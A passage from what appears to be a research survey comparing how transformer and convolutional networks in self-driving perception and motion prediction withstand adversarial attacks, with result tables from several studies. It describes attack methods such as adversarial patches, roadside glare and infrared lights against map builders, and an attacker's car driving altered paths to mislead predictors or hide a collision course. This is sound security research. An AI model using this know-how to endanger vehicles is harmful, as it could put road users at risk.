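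| BEVDepth | CNN | 33.2 | 4.7 | 20.1 | 23.6 | 17.3 |
| DETR3D | Transformer | 34.7 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 33.5 | 21.4 |
| BEVFormer | Transformer | 37.0 | 16.5 | 19.8 | 35.0 | 23.6 |

On average, the two transformers kept a little over 60% of their clean mAP, while the CNNs kept between 27% and 52%. The gap was widest under noise. Under defocus blur, BEVDepth did as well as the transformers.

Training may explain part of this. The transformers DETR3D and BEVFormer were trained on images with randomly altered brightness and colour, so the brightness test resembled their training data. None of the three CNNs were trained this way. BEVDet and BEVDepth also received much smaller images.

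Random input corruption has a milder effect on at least one occupancy network. These networks divide the space around the car into small cells and label what fills each one, instead of drawing boxes around objects. *OccStress* (2025) tests forecasts of these grids up to three seconds ahead. Corrupted images lowered the mean IoU of one forecaster, OccWorld, from 10.2 to 8.5, and corrupted lidar points lowered it from 11.0 to 9.8. These inputs were not adversarial, so an attack could lower the scores much more.

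### Small changes to every pixel

Zhu and colleagues then used FGSM and ten-step PGD to raise each detector's full training loss, which covers the class and box of every object. Their attack budgets are measured in levels on the 0–255 colour scale.

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP, PGD, ε = 0.1 | mAP, FGSM, ε = 1 | mAP, PGD, ε = 1 | NDS, PGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 29.8 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 9.3 | 19.1 |
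| BEVDet | 29.2 | 17.2 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| BEVDepth | 33.2 | 21.0 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 19.5 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 15.9 |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 15.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 11.7 |

In the paper's tests, the score of BEVFormer, the most accurate camera-based detector, fell from 37.0 to 6.3. The main text attributes this drop to PGD, but the appendix lists 6.3 for FGSM and 1.6 for PGD, so PGD did more damage than the main text suggests.

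The transformers' advantage under noise did not carry over to FGSM and PGD attacks. FCOS3D, the CNN that processes each image separately, kept the most accuracy at every budget. DETR3D came second under FGSM but fell behind all three CNNs under PGD, at least on mAP. FGSM is also a poor guide to robustness here because a larger budget could do less damage. DETR3D's mAP rose from 9.7 to 12.3 when the budget grew from 2 to 8, probably because the single large step overshot the most damaging change.

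The ranking also depends on the score used. After PGD, the transformers did worst on mAP but beat two of the three CNNs on NDS. DETR3D, for example, found fewer objects than BEVDet, yet its NDS was more than twice as high. Of DETR3D's 15.9 NDS points, 15.0 came from the five error terms, which are measured only on objects the detector still finds.

Zhu and colleagues blame the explicit BEV grid for the weakness of BEVDet, BEVDepth and BEVFormer. To check whether small images were the cause instead, they retrained BEVDet and BEVDepth with twice the image width and height. At an attack budget of 1, the two models' NDS rose to about 11, still well below FCOS3D's 19.1.

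They also compared DETR3D and BEVFormer, which share a ResNet-101 backbone. PGD disturbed the image features of both by almost the same amount (4.75 and 4.80 on their measure), so the difference had to arise later. In BEVFormer, the attack activated grid cells that contained no object, and the detector reported objects there. The grid covers all the ground around the car, so it has many empty cells that an attack can corrupt. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the false activations is mostly visual, and the two detectors differ in more than the grid.

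### One patch per object or one per category

Patches changed the ranking again. In one test, Zhu and colleagues optimized a new patch for every object in every image. In the other, they made a single patch for each category, such as cars, and pasted it on every object of that kind. The attacker then has to solve

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, L(\theta,\, A(x, \delta),\, y) \,\right]$$

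where $A$ pastes the patch $\delta$ onto the objects in image $x$, and the average runs over the whole dataset. A pattern that hides one car may do nothing to the next, so this is a harder problem.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Patch made per object | Patch made per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 29.8 | 14.6 | 22.0 |
| BEVDet | 29.2 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| BEVDepth | 33.2 | 9.2 | 16.3 |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 12.1 | 26.1 |
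| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 9.4 | 30.9 |

These figures are for patches sized at 2% of the object's box. BEVFormer moved from third to first, and FCOS3D from first to third. A printed patch that has to work on more than one car is closer to the category test, so the per-object ranking may be misleading about practical attacks.

DETR3D lost its lead over FCOS3D in a third test, on objects where two camera views overlap. Zhu and colleagues attached patches to these objects in 3D space, so that both cameras saw the same patch from different angles. With patches at 5%, DETR3D's NDS on these objects fell from 39.1 to 15.2 and BEVFormer's from 45.0 to 14.8, while FCOS3D's fell only from 32.5 to 22.2. Combining the views seems to have made the detectors more accurate on clean images but did not protect them against a patch that both cameras could see.

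### Detectors without a depth estimate

Xie and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about some transformers. They used PGD with a budget of 5, as well as patches made for each object. Half of their attacks aimed at an object's class and half at its position, heading and velocity. For the second goal, the attack maximized

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \|\hat{p}_i - p_i\|_1 + \|\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\|_1 + \|\hat{v}_i - v_i\|_1 \right)$$

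where $p_i$, $\theta_i$ and $v_i$ are the true position, heading and velocity of object $i$, and the hats mark the detector's estimates.

The table gives the mean NDS over all these attacks and the share of the clean score that each detector lost. The shares are approximate because the clean scores come from the full validation set and the attacked scores from a much smaller subset, nuScenes-mini. Differences of a few percentage points could come from the choice of scenes. Comparisons among the attacked scores are more reliable.

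| Detector | Depth estimate | Clean NDS | Attacked NDS | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | None | 42.2 | 17.6 | 58% |
| DETR3D, class-balanced training | None | 43.4 | 19.5 | 55% |
| BEVFormer-Small, single frame | None | 26.2 | 13.2 | 50% |
| BEVFormer-Base, single frame | None | 41.3 | 15.9 | 62% |
| PETR, ResNet-50 | None | 36.7 | 11.9 | 67% |
| PETR, VoVNet | None | 45.5 | 15.3 | 66% |
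| BEVDepth, ResNet-50 | Explicit | 40.6 | 14.9 | 63% |
| BEVDepth, ResNet-101 | Explicit | 41.7 | 15.3 | 63% |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | Explicit | 37.7 | 10.7 | 72% |
| BEVDet, ResNet-101 | Explicit | 38.6 | 12.7 | 67% |
| BEVDet, Swin-Tiny | Explicit | 40.4 | 10.7 | 73% |
| FCOS3D | Per image | 39.5 | 13.4 | 66% |
| PGD-Det | Per image | 40.9 | 14.4 | 65% |
| BEVFormer-Small, past frames | None | 47.9 | 15.9 | 67% |
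| BEVFormer-Base, past frames | None | 51.8 | 14.5 | 72% |
| BEVDet4D, past frame | Explicit | 45.7 | 15.9 | 65% |
| BEVDepth4D, past frame | Explicit | 48.4 | 21.4 | 56% |

(PGD-Det is a convolutional successor to FCOS3D. Its developers called it PGD, which has nothing to do with the attack.)

Xie and colleagues conclude that detectors without an explicit depth estimate have the potential to be more robust. This offers some support for transformers, since these detectors use attention to get from images to 3D, but the result rests largely on DETR3D. With the same ResNet-50 backbone, PETR scored lower than BEVDepth. DETR3D's input images also had about eight times as many pixels as BEVDepth's, and larger images improved robustness in the retraining test by Zhu and colleagues.

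BEVDet allows a more direct comparison of convolution and attention because only the image backbone changed. Under attack, its NDS was 10.69 with a ResNet-50 and 10.74 with Swin-Tiny, a transformer of similar size, so neither backbone was better overall. Swin-Tiny did better against patches meant to corrupt the predicted class (13.7 vs. 11.0) but worse against pixel changes meant to corrupt the predicted position (10.6 vs. 12.4).

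Changes to training and depth estimation had larger effects. BEVDepth, which learns depth from lidar during training, scored 4.2 points higher than BEVDet with the same backbone. Training DETR3D more often on rare classes, such as motorcycles, raised its score by 1.9 points.

### Why the studies differ on BEV

Zhu and colleagues found that BEV detectors were more vulnerable to attack than non-BEV detectors, while Xie and colleagues found them more robust to attacks on position. The findings conflict partly because the two studies classified DETR3D differently. It predicts boxes in 3D space but never builds a grid, so Zhu and colleagues counted it as a non-BEV detector and Xie and colleagues as a BEV detector. Its good results therefore favored non-BEV detectors in the first study and BEV detectors in the second.

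The goal of the attack matters more. These are the NDS values from Xie and colleagues for pixel attacks alone, with the ResNet-101 versions of BEVDet and BEVDepth:

| Detector | Attack on class | Attack on position, heading and velocity |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| PGD-Det | 17.0 | 11.1 |
| BEVDet | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| BEVDepth | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| DETR3D | 17.0 | 17.1 |

The two detectors that process images separately withstood attacks on an object's class better than BEVDet and BEVDepth, as in the study by Zhu and colleagues, but BEVDet and BEVDepth did better when the attack targeted position. Zhu and colleagues attacked class and position together through the training loss, so their experiment couldn't reveal this difference. The two sets of results are compatible, and neither shows that BEV detectors are less robust in general.

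DETR3D's lead over FCOS3D also depends on the attack's goal and strength. The lead was small for attacks on class and large for attacks on position. Under AutoPGD, a stronger version of PGD, DETR3D's NDS was 13.7, below FCOS3D's 15.6 and PGD-Det's 17.0, while all three had almost the same mAP, between 5.1 and 5.4. Transformers' apparent lead in image classification also shrank or vanished under stronger attacks.

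### Past frames

Using earlier frames can help a detector withstand an attack on the current one, if the earlier frames are clean. BEVDet4D and BEVDepth4D combine the current frame with an earlier one. When Xie and colleagues attacked only the current frame, the clean earlier frame raised NDS under attack from 10.7 (BEVDet) to 15.9 (BEVDet4D) and from 14.9 (BEVDepth) to 21.4 (BEVDepth4D).

The attack on BEVFormer covered every frame. The Base version scored 14.5 with memory and 15.9 without, although memory had added more than 10 points on clean images. The error in its stored BEV features built up from 0.11 in the first attacked frame to 0.27 in the third, then levelled off between 0.22 and 0.28 up to the eleventh. When only the last frame of a clean sequence was attacked, the error was 0.16. Under the same continuous attack, memory raised BEVFormer-Small's score from 13.2 to 15.9, so memory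 doesn't always hurt when every frame is attacked.

In a test by Zhu and colleagues, using past frames helped even though those frames also contained the attack. They attached patches to the objects in a scene and kept each patch the same from frame to frame. With patches at 5%, BEVFormer's NDS was 35.0, compared with 30.3 for a version without memory. BEVDet4D also beat BEVDet, by 17.5 to 12.7.

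The outcomes probably differ because Xie and colleagues calculated a new perturbation for every frame, whereas a fixed patch has to work in all of them. A printed patch can't change as the car approaches, so memory should help more against it than against an attacker who controls the camera feed. Even without memory, BEVFormer beat DETR3D, which scored 28.3 in the same test, so memory is not the whole reason for BEVFormer's good results with reused patches.

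### Transfer between detectors

To test transfer, Xie and colleagues optimized a universal patch on each of seven detectors and pasted it onto objects in new scenes. Any patch hides part of an object, so they compared each result with that of a random patch of the same size. The table shows the resulting fall in mAP.

| Patch made on | Tried on FCOS3D | Tried on BEVDepth | Tried on PETR | Tried on DETR3D | Tried on BEVFormer |
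|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 70% | 41% | 73% | 25% | 22% |
| BEVDepth | 4% | 7% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| PETR | 23% | 20% | 51% | 13% | 9% |
| DETR3D | 19% | 15% | 13% | 7% | 2% |
| BEVFormer | 12% | 10% | 9% | 6% | 5% |

Patches made on FCOS3D, a CNN, transferred best, even to transformers. PETR lost 73% of its mAP to an FCOS3D patch, more than it lost to a patch made on PETR itself. DETR3D and BEVFormer, which are also transformers, resisted the same patch much better, so being a transformer doesn't by itself determine how well a detector resists these attacks.

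PETR's weakness fits the earlier finding that patches can capture attention, since PETR, unlike DETR3D, compares its queries with image keys. PETR with a ResNet-50 also had the lowest NDS of all the detectors against patches aimed at the class. This suggests that the patches may have captured PETR's attention, but the study did not measure whether they did.

The low figures in the other rows are weaker evidence against transfer than they seem. The patches made on BEVDepth, DETR3D and BEVFormer barely worked even on the detectors they were made on, with drops of 5% to 7%. They failed to transfer mostly because they were poor patches. A better search might find patches that do more harm, both to these models and to other detectors.

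Zhu and colleagues found that attacks using pixel changes transferred best between models with similar architectures, and that whether a model used a BEV grid made little difference.

### Cameras combined with lidar

Zhu and colleagues tested two fusion detectors, TransFusion and BEVFusion, and both contain transformer blocks. TransFusion proposes objects from the lidar points and then brings in the images. BEVFusion merges image and lidar features into one BEV grid before proposing objects.

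| Detector | Clean mAP | Images attacked, PGD, ε = 1 | Images attacked, PGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.2 | 48.7 | 28.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 30.7 | 7.5 |

Lidar helped a lot, since every camera-only detector scored 1.2 or less at the larger budget. But BEVFusion lost almost nine tenths of its mAP even though its lidar data was intact. Good clean accuracy from two sensors doesn't guarantee that one of them can take over when an attacker corrupts the other. When the attack altered only the lidar points, the order reversed and BEVFusion held up better. It was again more vulnerable when the attack altered both lidar and camera data.

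Ordinary image damage hardly affected either detector. TransFusion kept at least 65.5 mAP under all twelve disturbances but scored only 39.8 at night, even though lidar doesn't need daylight. The night scenes may be harder for other reasons, such as rare or missing object classes, so they are a doubtful measure of how well any of these detectors works in the dark.

### Hiding a turn from a map builder

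Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, describe their attacks as the first on online map builders. They began with an error the networks make even without an attack, drawing roads as more symmetrical than they are. Of 100 nuScenes scenes where one road edge turned away and the other stayed fairly straight, MapTR drew 31 as symmetrical (the paper's text gives 35) and VectorMapNet drew 60.

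The attacks exploit this bias. One is meant to make a turn disappear from the map, and the other to make it appear too early. The attacker may act only from the roadside and may query the network at most 400 times. The researchers simulated glare from a light, which they positioned without knowledge of the network's internals, and a patch, which they optimized with full knowledge of them.

In attacks meant to hide a turn, glare lowered MapTR's mAP from 47.1 to 40.2 and the patch lowered it to 41.9. With glare, a random search using the same number of queries lowered mAP to 42.2. This metric understates the advantage of the targeted search because it averages over the whole map, while the attacker needs only one road edge to be wrong. The share of scenes with a goal the planner couldn't reach rose from 27% to 34% with the random search and to 44% with the targeted one.

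Lou and colleagues suspect that attention contributes to the bias. MapTR's query for one road edge exchanges information with the queries for the others, so when glare hides the start of a turn, the network may copy the straight edge opposite. The training data could also explain the bias, because only about a fifth of the nuScenes scenes they classified were asymmetric. They tested neither a decoder without this exchange nor a convolutional map builder, so the experiment can't show how much of the bias comes from attention.

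VectorMapNet and GeMap were also vulnerable. Glare settings found on MapTR lowered VectorMapNet's mAP from 43.4 to 39.9 without further search. A direct attack on the newer GeMap lowered its score by 5.7 points with cameras alone and by 3.4 points with cameras and lidar.

VAD, the end-to-end driving model, did far worse. Its map score fell from 50.8 to between 19.4 and 25.3, depending on the attack. The average error of its planned path rose from 0.77 metres to about 3.7 metres under all four combinations of attack goal and method. Some of the damage may have come from the test set-up, because it is odd for such different attacks to cause such similar errors, and the results for VAD include no test with random interference for comparison.

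### Two lights and newer map builders

In *TwinIR*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined cases where an attack with a single light had failed. The network often still drew the turn correctly because another visible road edge curved the same way. The dependence between edges that had helped the attacker could therefore also help the network recover. Their attack uses up to two near-infrared sources, the second of which disturbs the edge that would otherwise reveal the turn. The attacker can query the network but has no access to its internals.

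| Map builder | Year | Clean mAP | One light | Up to two infrared sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 2023 | 47.1 | 40.1 | 38.1 |
| MGMap | 2024 | 59.6 | 52.6 | 51.4 |
| DAMap | 2025 | 60.7 | 54.2 | 51.9 |

Two years of progress on the benchmark had made the newer networks much more accurate on clean images, but they lost nearly as many points as MapTR under this attack. The last two columns are harder to compare because they differ in the type of light as well as the number of sources. The attack also needs cameras that register near-infrared light. The test vehicle's cameras had no filter to block it, and a car with such a filter might be much harder to fool.

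### Shadows and wet roads

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator trained on driving scenes to search for natural-looking changes that mislead MapTR. The method, MIRAGE, starts from real camera images, keeps the road layout fixed and varies features such as shadows or how wet the road is. The attacker has full knowledge of MapTR.

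MIRAGE suppressed 57.7% of MapTR's road-edge detections. PGD, which could change every pixel directly, suppressed 72%. MIRAGE also added an average of 1.88 false road edges per scene, a goal at which PGD and an optimized patch both failed. PGD's failure is surprising given how freely it could alter the image, and may reflect how the researchers set it up rather than a real limit.

Two vision-language models classified 80% to 84% of the MIRAGE images as realistic, compared with about 97% of the originals and at most 9% of the images with patches. People might judge the images differently. Wang and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in unaltered nuScenes images, so some of these failures can happen on an ordinary wet road without an attack.

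## Attack experiments on motion predictors

Unlike detectors and map builders, motion predictors take tracks and a map as input, so an attacker has far fewer numbers to change. For a car in nuScenes, a predictor usually receives only four past positions, half a second apart. But an attacker can change these positions by driving nearby, without touching the self-driving car's cameras or software.

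The experiments in this section are open-loop. Researchers altered the input and measured how wrong the forecast became, but the self-driving car didn't act on that forecast.

### What the attacker can change

In most of these experiments, the attacker controls another vehicle. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this could work on a real road. The attacker first forecasts the surrounding traffic for the next few seconds, because the predictor also uses the movements of those vehicles. A program then computes a slightly altered path for the attacker's vehicle, which must follow it exactly, for example under software control. The self-driving car's perception can work perfectly throughout, since the attacker's vehicle really does drive the altered path.

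An attacker could also falsify the tracked positions, either inside the car's software or by deceiving its sensors. The false track then doesn't have to be one a vehicle could drive. A third option is to falsify the stored map.

Let $X$ be the observed track, $Y$ the path the vehicle takes afterwards and $f$ the predictor. The attack looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta \in C} \; E\left(f(X + \delta),\, Y\right)$$

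where $C$ is the set of permitted changes and $E$ is an error such as ADE or FDE. For attacks that aim at a particular mistake, Zhang and colleagues measure the error in one direction:

$$D = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat{p}_t - p_t) \cdot r_t$$

Here $\hat{p}_t$ and $p_t$ are the predicted and true positions, and $r_t$ is a unit vector pointing left, right, forwards or backwards from the vehicle. A forecast that is too far left can look like a lane change, and one too far back can look like braking.

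The limits in $C$ should keep the path drivable and inconspicuous. Zhang and colleagues kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of each dataset's mean. They also kept every position within 1 metre of the original. Lanes in their data are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane can move 1 metre to either side without leaving it.

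### A forecast without a neural network

Changing a single recorded position can shift even a very simple forecast by several metres. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the software records its position every 0.1 seconds, so the last two positions are 0.8 metres apart. A simple predictor divides this distance by the time between them and assumes that the speed stays constant.

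If an attacker shifts the last position forward by 0.2 metres, the estimated speed becomes 1.0/0.1 = 10 metres per second. After three seconds, the forecast is about 6 metres too far ahead. In general, a shift of $\delta$ in the last position moves the forecast for time $T$ by

$$\delta \left(1 + \frac{T}{\Delta t}\right)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between positions. The shift also implies an extra acceleration of $\delta / \Delta t^2$, so the spacing affects both how much damage it does and whether a car could produce it:

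| Time between positions | Change in estimated speed | Change in forecast after 3 s | Extra acceleration implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.0 m/s | 6.2 m | 20 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 0.4 m/s | 1.4 m | 0.8 m/s² |

A predictor can reduce the effect by using more of the track. If it fits a straight line through eleven positions covering one second, the same 0.2-metre shift moves the forecast by only about 0.3 metres. But an attacker who can shift all eleven positions by up to 0.2 metres, the early ones backwards and the late ones forwards, can still move the forecast by 1.9 metres.

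Physical limits on a car's motion rule out many of these shifts. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) puts the maximum acceleration of a top sports car at around 10 metres per second squared, half of what the shift at 0.1-second spacing would require. An attacker's car that can add only 2 metres per second squared can move the last position by 2 centimetres in the final interval, which changes the forecast by about 0.6 metres.

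The attacker could instead accelerate at that rate for a whole second. The car would then be 1 metre ahead of its original track, just within the deviation limit, and the two-point forecast would move by almost 7 metres. But the car really would be travelling 2 metres per second faster, so the new forecast might be correct. An experiment that compares the new forecast with the original recording would still count the difference as an error.

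### Driving an altered path

Zhang and colleagues attacked three predictors. FQA uses an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. GRIP++ combines graph convolution with a recurrent network, and Trajectron++ combines a graph of road users with several recurrent networks. The researchers tested each predictor on three datasets, and ran Trajectron++ on nuScenes with and without a map, for ten combinations of model and data.

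When the attacker had full knowledge of the predictor, the attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. In 62% of the attacks that pushed the forecast in a chosen direction, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, half the width of a lane. Zhang and colleagues treat deviations above this threshold as likely to affect the self-driving car's decisions, because the last predicted position is then probably in another lane.

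Stricter conditions made the attack weaker, as these results on Apolloscape, a dataset of Chinese city traffic, show:

| Attack | Increase in ADE | Increase in FDE | Deviations above 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, positions shifted by up to 1 m | 239% | 206% | 54% |
| One forecast, positions shifted by up to 0.2 m | 86% | 80% | 27% |
| Every forecast for 3 s, positions shifted by up to 1 m | 142% | 127% | 22% |

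The last row matters most for driving, because a planner receives a new forecast several times per second. A path that makes one forecast wrong has to continue in a way that makes the next one wrong too, which leaves the attacker fewer paths to choose from.

An attacker who could only query the predictor did about as well as one with full knowledge of it. Zhang and colleagues say this is because a short track contains few numbers and the limits narrow the search further. In an attack on a camera, a search without gradients has to cover millions of colour values.

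The researchers also deleted half or all of the other road users from the scene, and the error under attack hardly changed. The damage therefore came mainly through the attacker's own track rather than the edges linking road users in the graph. The jumps that occur when a car crosses a distance threshold and gains a new neighbour may be a weakness, but this attack didn't depend on them.

Before the attack, Trajectron++ had the lowest error on all three datasets. After the attack, FQA had a lower error than Trajectron++ on two of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FQA's reliance on the last two positions, which makes changes to earlier positions ineffective. Trajectron++ calculates speeds and other features from every position, so each one gives the attacker some influence. Relying on the last two positions would be riskier if they were 0.1 seconds apart, but in Apolloscape they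 are 0.5 seconds apart.

How well attacks transferred between models depended strongly on the target. Paths made for GRIP++ produced 61% as much error on FQA as on GRIP++, but only 16% as much on Trajectron++. The extra features that make Trajectron++ vulnerable to attacks designed for it also seem to make it harder to fool with attacks designed for other models.

### Paths that a car can follow

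Cao and colleagues objected that these limits were too loose. The highest acceleration in nuScenes is above 20 metres per second squared, which no ordinary car can reach. Accelerations estimated from positions half a second apart are unreliable, so limits based on them allow impossible paths. When Cao and colleagues used realistic limits instead, Zhang and colleagues' attack almost stopped working.

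Their own attack, AdvDO, changes acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$ (how sharply the car turns) instead of positions. A simple vehicle model then calculates the path. Its equations for speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ are

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t \, \Delta t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_t \, \kappa_t \, \Delta t$$

The path is drivable if $a$ and $\kappa$ stay within a car's physical limits. Because the recorded positions are sparse, AdvDO first reconstructs a much denser version of the track.

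The attack targeted the transformer AgentFormer and Trajectron++. AgentFormer lets one road user's state at one moment directly affect another's state at a later moment, whereas Trajectron++ handles time and interactions in separate parts of the network. The first four columns of results below give ADE in metres and the last two give FDE. "Current state fixed" means the altered track must end with the car's original position and speed.

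| Predictor | No attack | Zhang and colleagues' attack, realistic limits | AdvDO, current state fixed | AdvDO | FDE, no attack | FDE, AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 | 3.81 | 5.75 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 | 4.82 | 6.01 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 | 4.10 | 8.56 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 | 5.00 | 9.36 |

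Fixing the current state removed most of the attack's effect. For AgentFormer with a map, the increase in ADE fell from 85% to 22%. This is consistent with the simple speed calculation, in which the end of the track has the most influence.

Cao and colleagues found that the attack changed AgentFormer's forecast for the attacker's car more than it changed Trajectron++'s. They suggest that the direct links between past and future states make AgentFormer more vulnerable. The table only partly supports this. AdvDO raised ADE by 73% to 85% for AgentFormer and by 70% for Trajectron++, but it raised FDE by 25% to 51% for AgentFormer and by 87% to 109% for Trajectron++. With the current state fixed, both errors rose proportionally more for Trajectron++. The models also differ in many ways besides their use of attention, so these results are weak evidence against transformers.

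The attack affected forecasts for other road users less than the forecast for the attacker's own car, because it could reach those forecasts only through the layers that model interactions. For these road users, the transformer AgentFormer and the graph network Trajectron++ again had similar ADE under attack, at 2.03 and 1.98 metres respectively.

### Restricting the attacker's future path

AdvDO ensures that a car could drive the altered track up to the moment of the forecast, but not that the car could then continue as it did in the recording. If an attacker speeds up before a junction and the predictor no longer expects a left turn, the prediction may be right, because the car may now be going too fast to turn.

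Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) therefore altered past and future positions together and required the future path to stay close to the original manoeuvre. They attacked Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator, with positions 0.1 seconds apart. Each forecast covered only 1.2 seconds, so the errors are much smaller than in tests on nuScenes. The deviation limit was 0.9 metres throughout.

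| What the attack changes | ADE | Mean acceleration of the altered past |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² |
| Past positions, with limits from the dataset's statistics | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² |
| Past acceleration and steering | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Past and future acceleration and steering | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Directly changing positions caused the largest errors, but a car would have to accelerate at more than 5 g to follow the altered path. Limits based on the dataset barely helped. Schumann and colleagues point out that these limits were very wide because the data include simulated crashes with extreme accelerations. When they restricted the whole path to realistic driving, only about 3% of the added error remained.

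The last row probably understates what a realistic attacker could do. Under the same restrictions, ADE rose to 0.58 metres when the attack targeted the final position instead of the average error, so the search for the largest ADE had evidently stopped well short of the worst case. Even so, the table is a good reason to doubt that another driver could cause the large errors reported for attacks that move positions freely. Those errors remain relevant if an attacker can falsify the track itself.

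Schumann and colleagues also tried to hide a coming collision. The attacker's future path leads into the self-driving car, while the past track keeps the forecast looking normal. About 72% of the altered paths put the attacker on a collision course that the forecast did not show. These attacks moved the past positions by less than 8 centimetres, so the predictor received almost the same track as for an ordinary left turn. Probably no predictor could tell the two apart from the track alone. The result may therefore reflect the limits of forecasting a hostile driver more than a flaw in Trajectron++.

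### Attacks with yes-or-no feedback

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker learns only whether an attack has succeeded. An attack succeeds when the forecast error exceeds a preset threshold, such as an ADE of 7.5 metres on nuScenes. The method starts from a random altered track that exceeds the threshold. It then alternates steps sideways with steps towards the original track, keeping only those after which the attack still succeeds. In the main tests, it could query the predictor up to 1,000 times per scene.

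| Predictor | Dataset | ADE before | ADE after | Ratio | Attacks that faked a manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 4.34 m | 8.27 m | 1.9 | 81% |
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 1.66 m | 4.68 m | 2.8 | 76% |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 3.84 m | 8.15 m | 2.1 | 78% |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 1.00 m | 4.23 m | 4.2 | 80% |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 1.99 m | 4.05 m | 2.0 | 41% |

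On Apolloscape, the ratio of error after the attack to error before it was 4.2 for Trajectron++ and 2.8 for GRIP++. Trajectron++ looks much more vulnerable by this measure mainly because its error was lower to begin with. Once the error passes the threshold, the attack stops increasing it, and the two predictors ended with similar errors.

The last column is more informative, since it shows how often the attack made a car appear to turn, change lanes, brake or accelerate while staying within a vehicle model's limits. The two predictors were about equally easy to fool without a map, but adding one cut the attack's success rate against Trajectron++ by almost half. Zhang and colleagues had also found that a map reduced Trajectron++'s error by 31% under attack and by 22% without one. A map gives the predictor information that doesn't depend on the attacker's driving.

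Li and colleagues report changes of 0.12 to 0.45 metres, averaged over the track, so individual positions may have moved further. The paper calls these figures mean squared errors, though it gives them in metres.

Yes-or-no feedback is easier to get than gradients, but it is still hard to get on a road because another driver can't see the self-driving car's forecasts. The attacker would need a copy of the predictor to query in advance, or would have to infer the forecasts from how the car reacts.

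### Four predictors trained under the same conditions

The studies so far used each predictor largely as its developers had designed it. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) used the same software to train and test four predictors on the same data. Two of them, Wayformer and AutoBot, are transformers. FJMP is a graph network that passes messages from road users to those they are likely to influence. ADAPT encodes lanes and tracks as polylines, much like VectorNet, and relates them through attention.

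The test scenes came from rounD, a set of recordings of German roundabouts. The researchers trained one copy of each predictor on other rounD recordings and another on Argoverse 2, which is larger and more varied. They used the realistic kind of attack, which changes acceleration and steering and also restricts the future path. They couldn't attack FJMP directly because part of its software blocks gradients, so they tested it only on paths made to attack the other predictors. The table shows minADE in metres for a deviation limit of 1 metre.

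| Predictor | Training data | No attack | Path made for ADAPT | Path made for AutoBot | Path made for Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | rounD | 1.74 | 2.32 | 1.79 | 1.83 |
| FJMP | rounD | 2.02 | 12.52 | 12.57 | 12.66 |
| AutoBot | rounD | 1.65 | 14.49 | 14.49 | 14.49 |
| Wayformer | rounD | 1.36 | 10.31 | 10.16 | 10.23 |
| ADAPT | Argoverse 2 | 3.06 | 3.61 | 3.19 | 3.23 |
| FJMP | Argoverse 2 | 5.81 | 6.88 | 6.54 | 6.54 |
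| AutoBot | Argoverse 2 | 5.00 | 9.45 | 9.30 | 9.30 |
| Wayformer | Argoverse 2 | 3.21 | 8.53 | 8.26 | 8.33 |

Among the predictors trained on rounD, Wayformer was the most accurate without an attack, but its error rose more than sevenfold under attack. ADAPT's error rose by only a third, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Both use attention, so this difference couldn't have been predicted from the label "transformer". FJMP, the graph network, did about as badly as the two transformers.

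Schumann and colleagues conclude that both the architecture and the training data affect robustness. Training on Argoverse 2, a large and varied dataset, limited the damage for FJMP, AutoBot and Wayformer. However, the attacks were generated against copies of the models trained on rounD and then transferred to the copies trained on Argoverse 2. The benefit also largely disappeared when the researchers briefly trained the Argoverse 2 copies further on rounD, after which the error under attack was about 12 metres for FJMP and AutoBot and between 9 and 10 metres for Wayformer.

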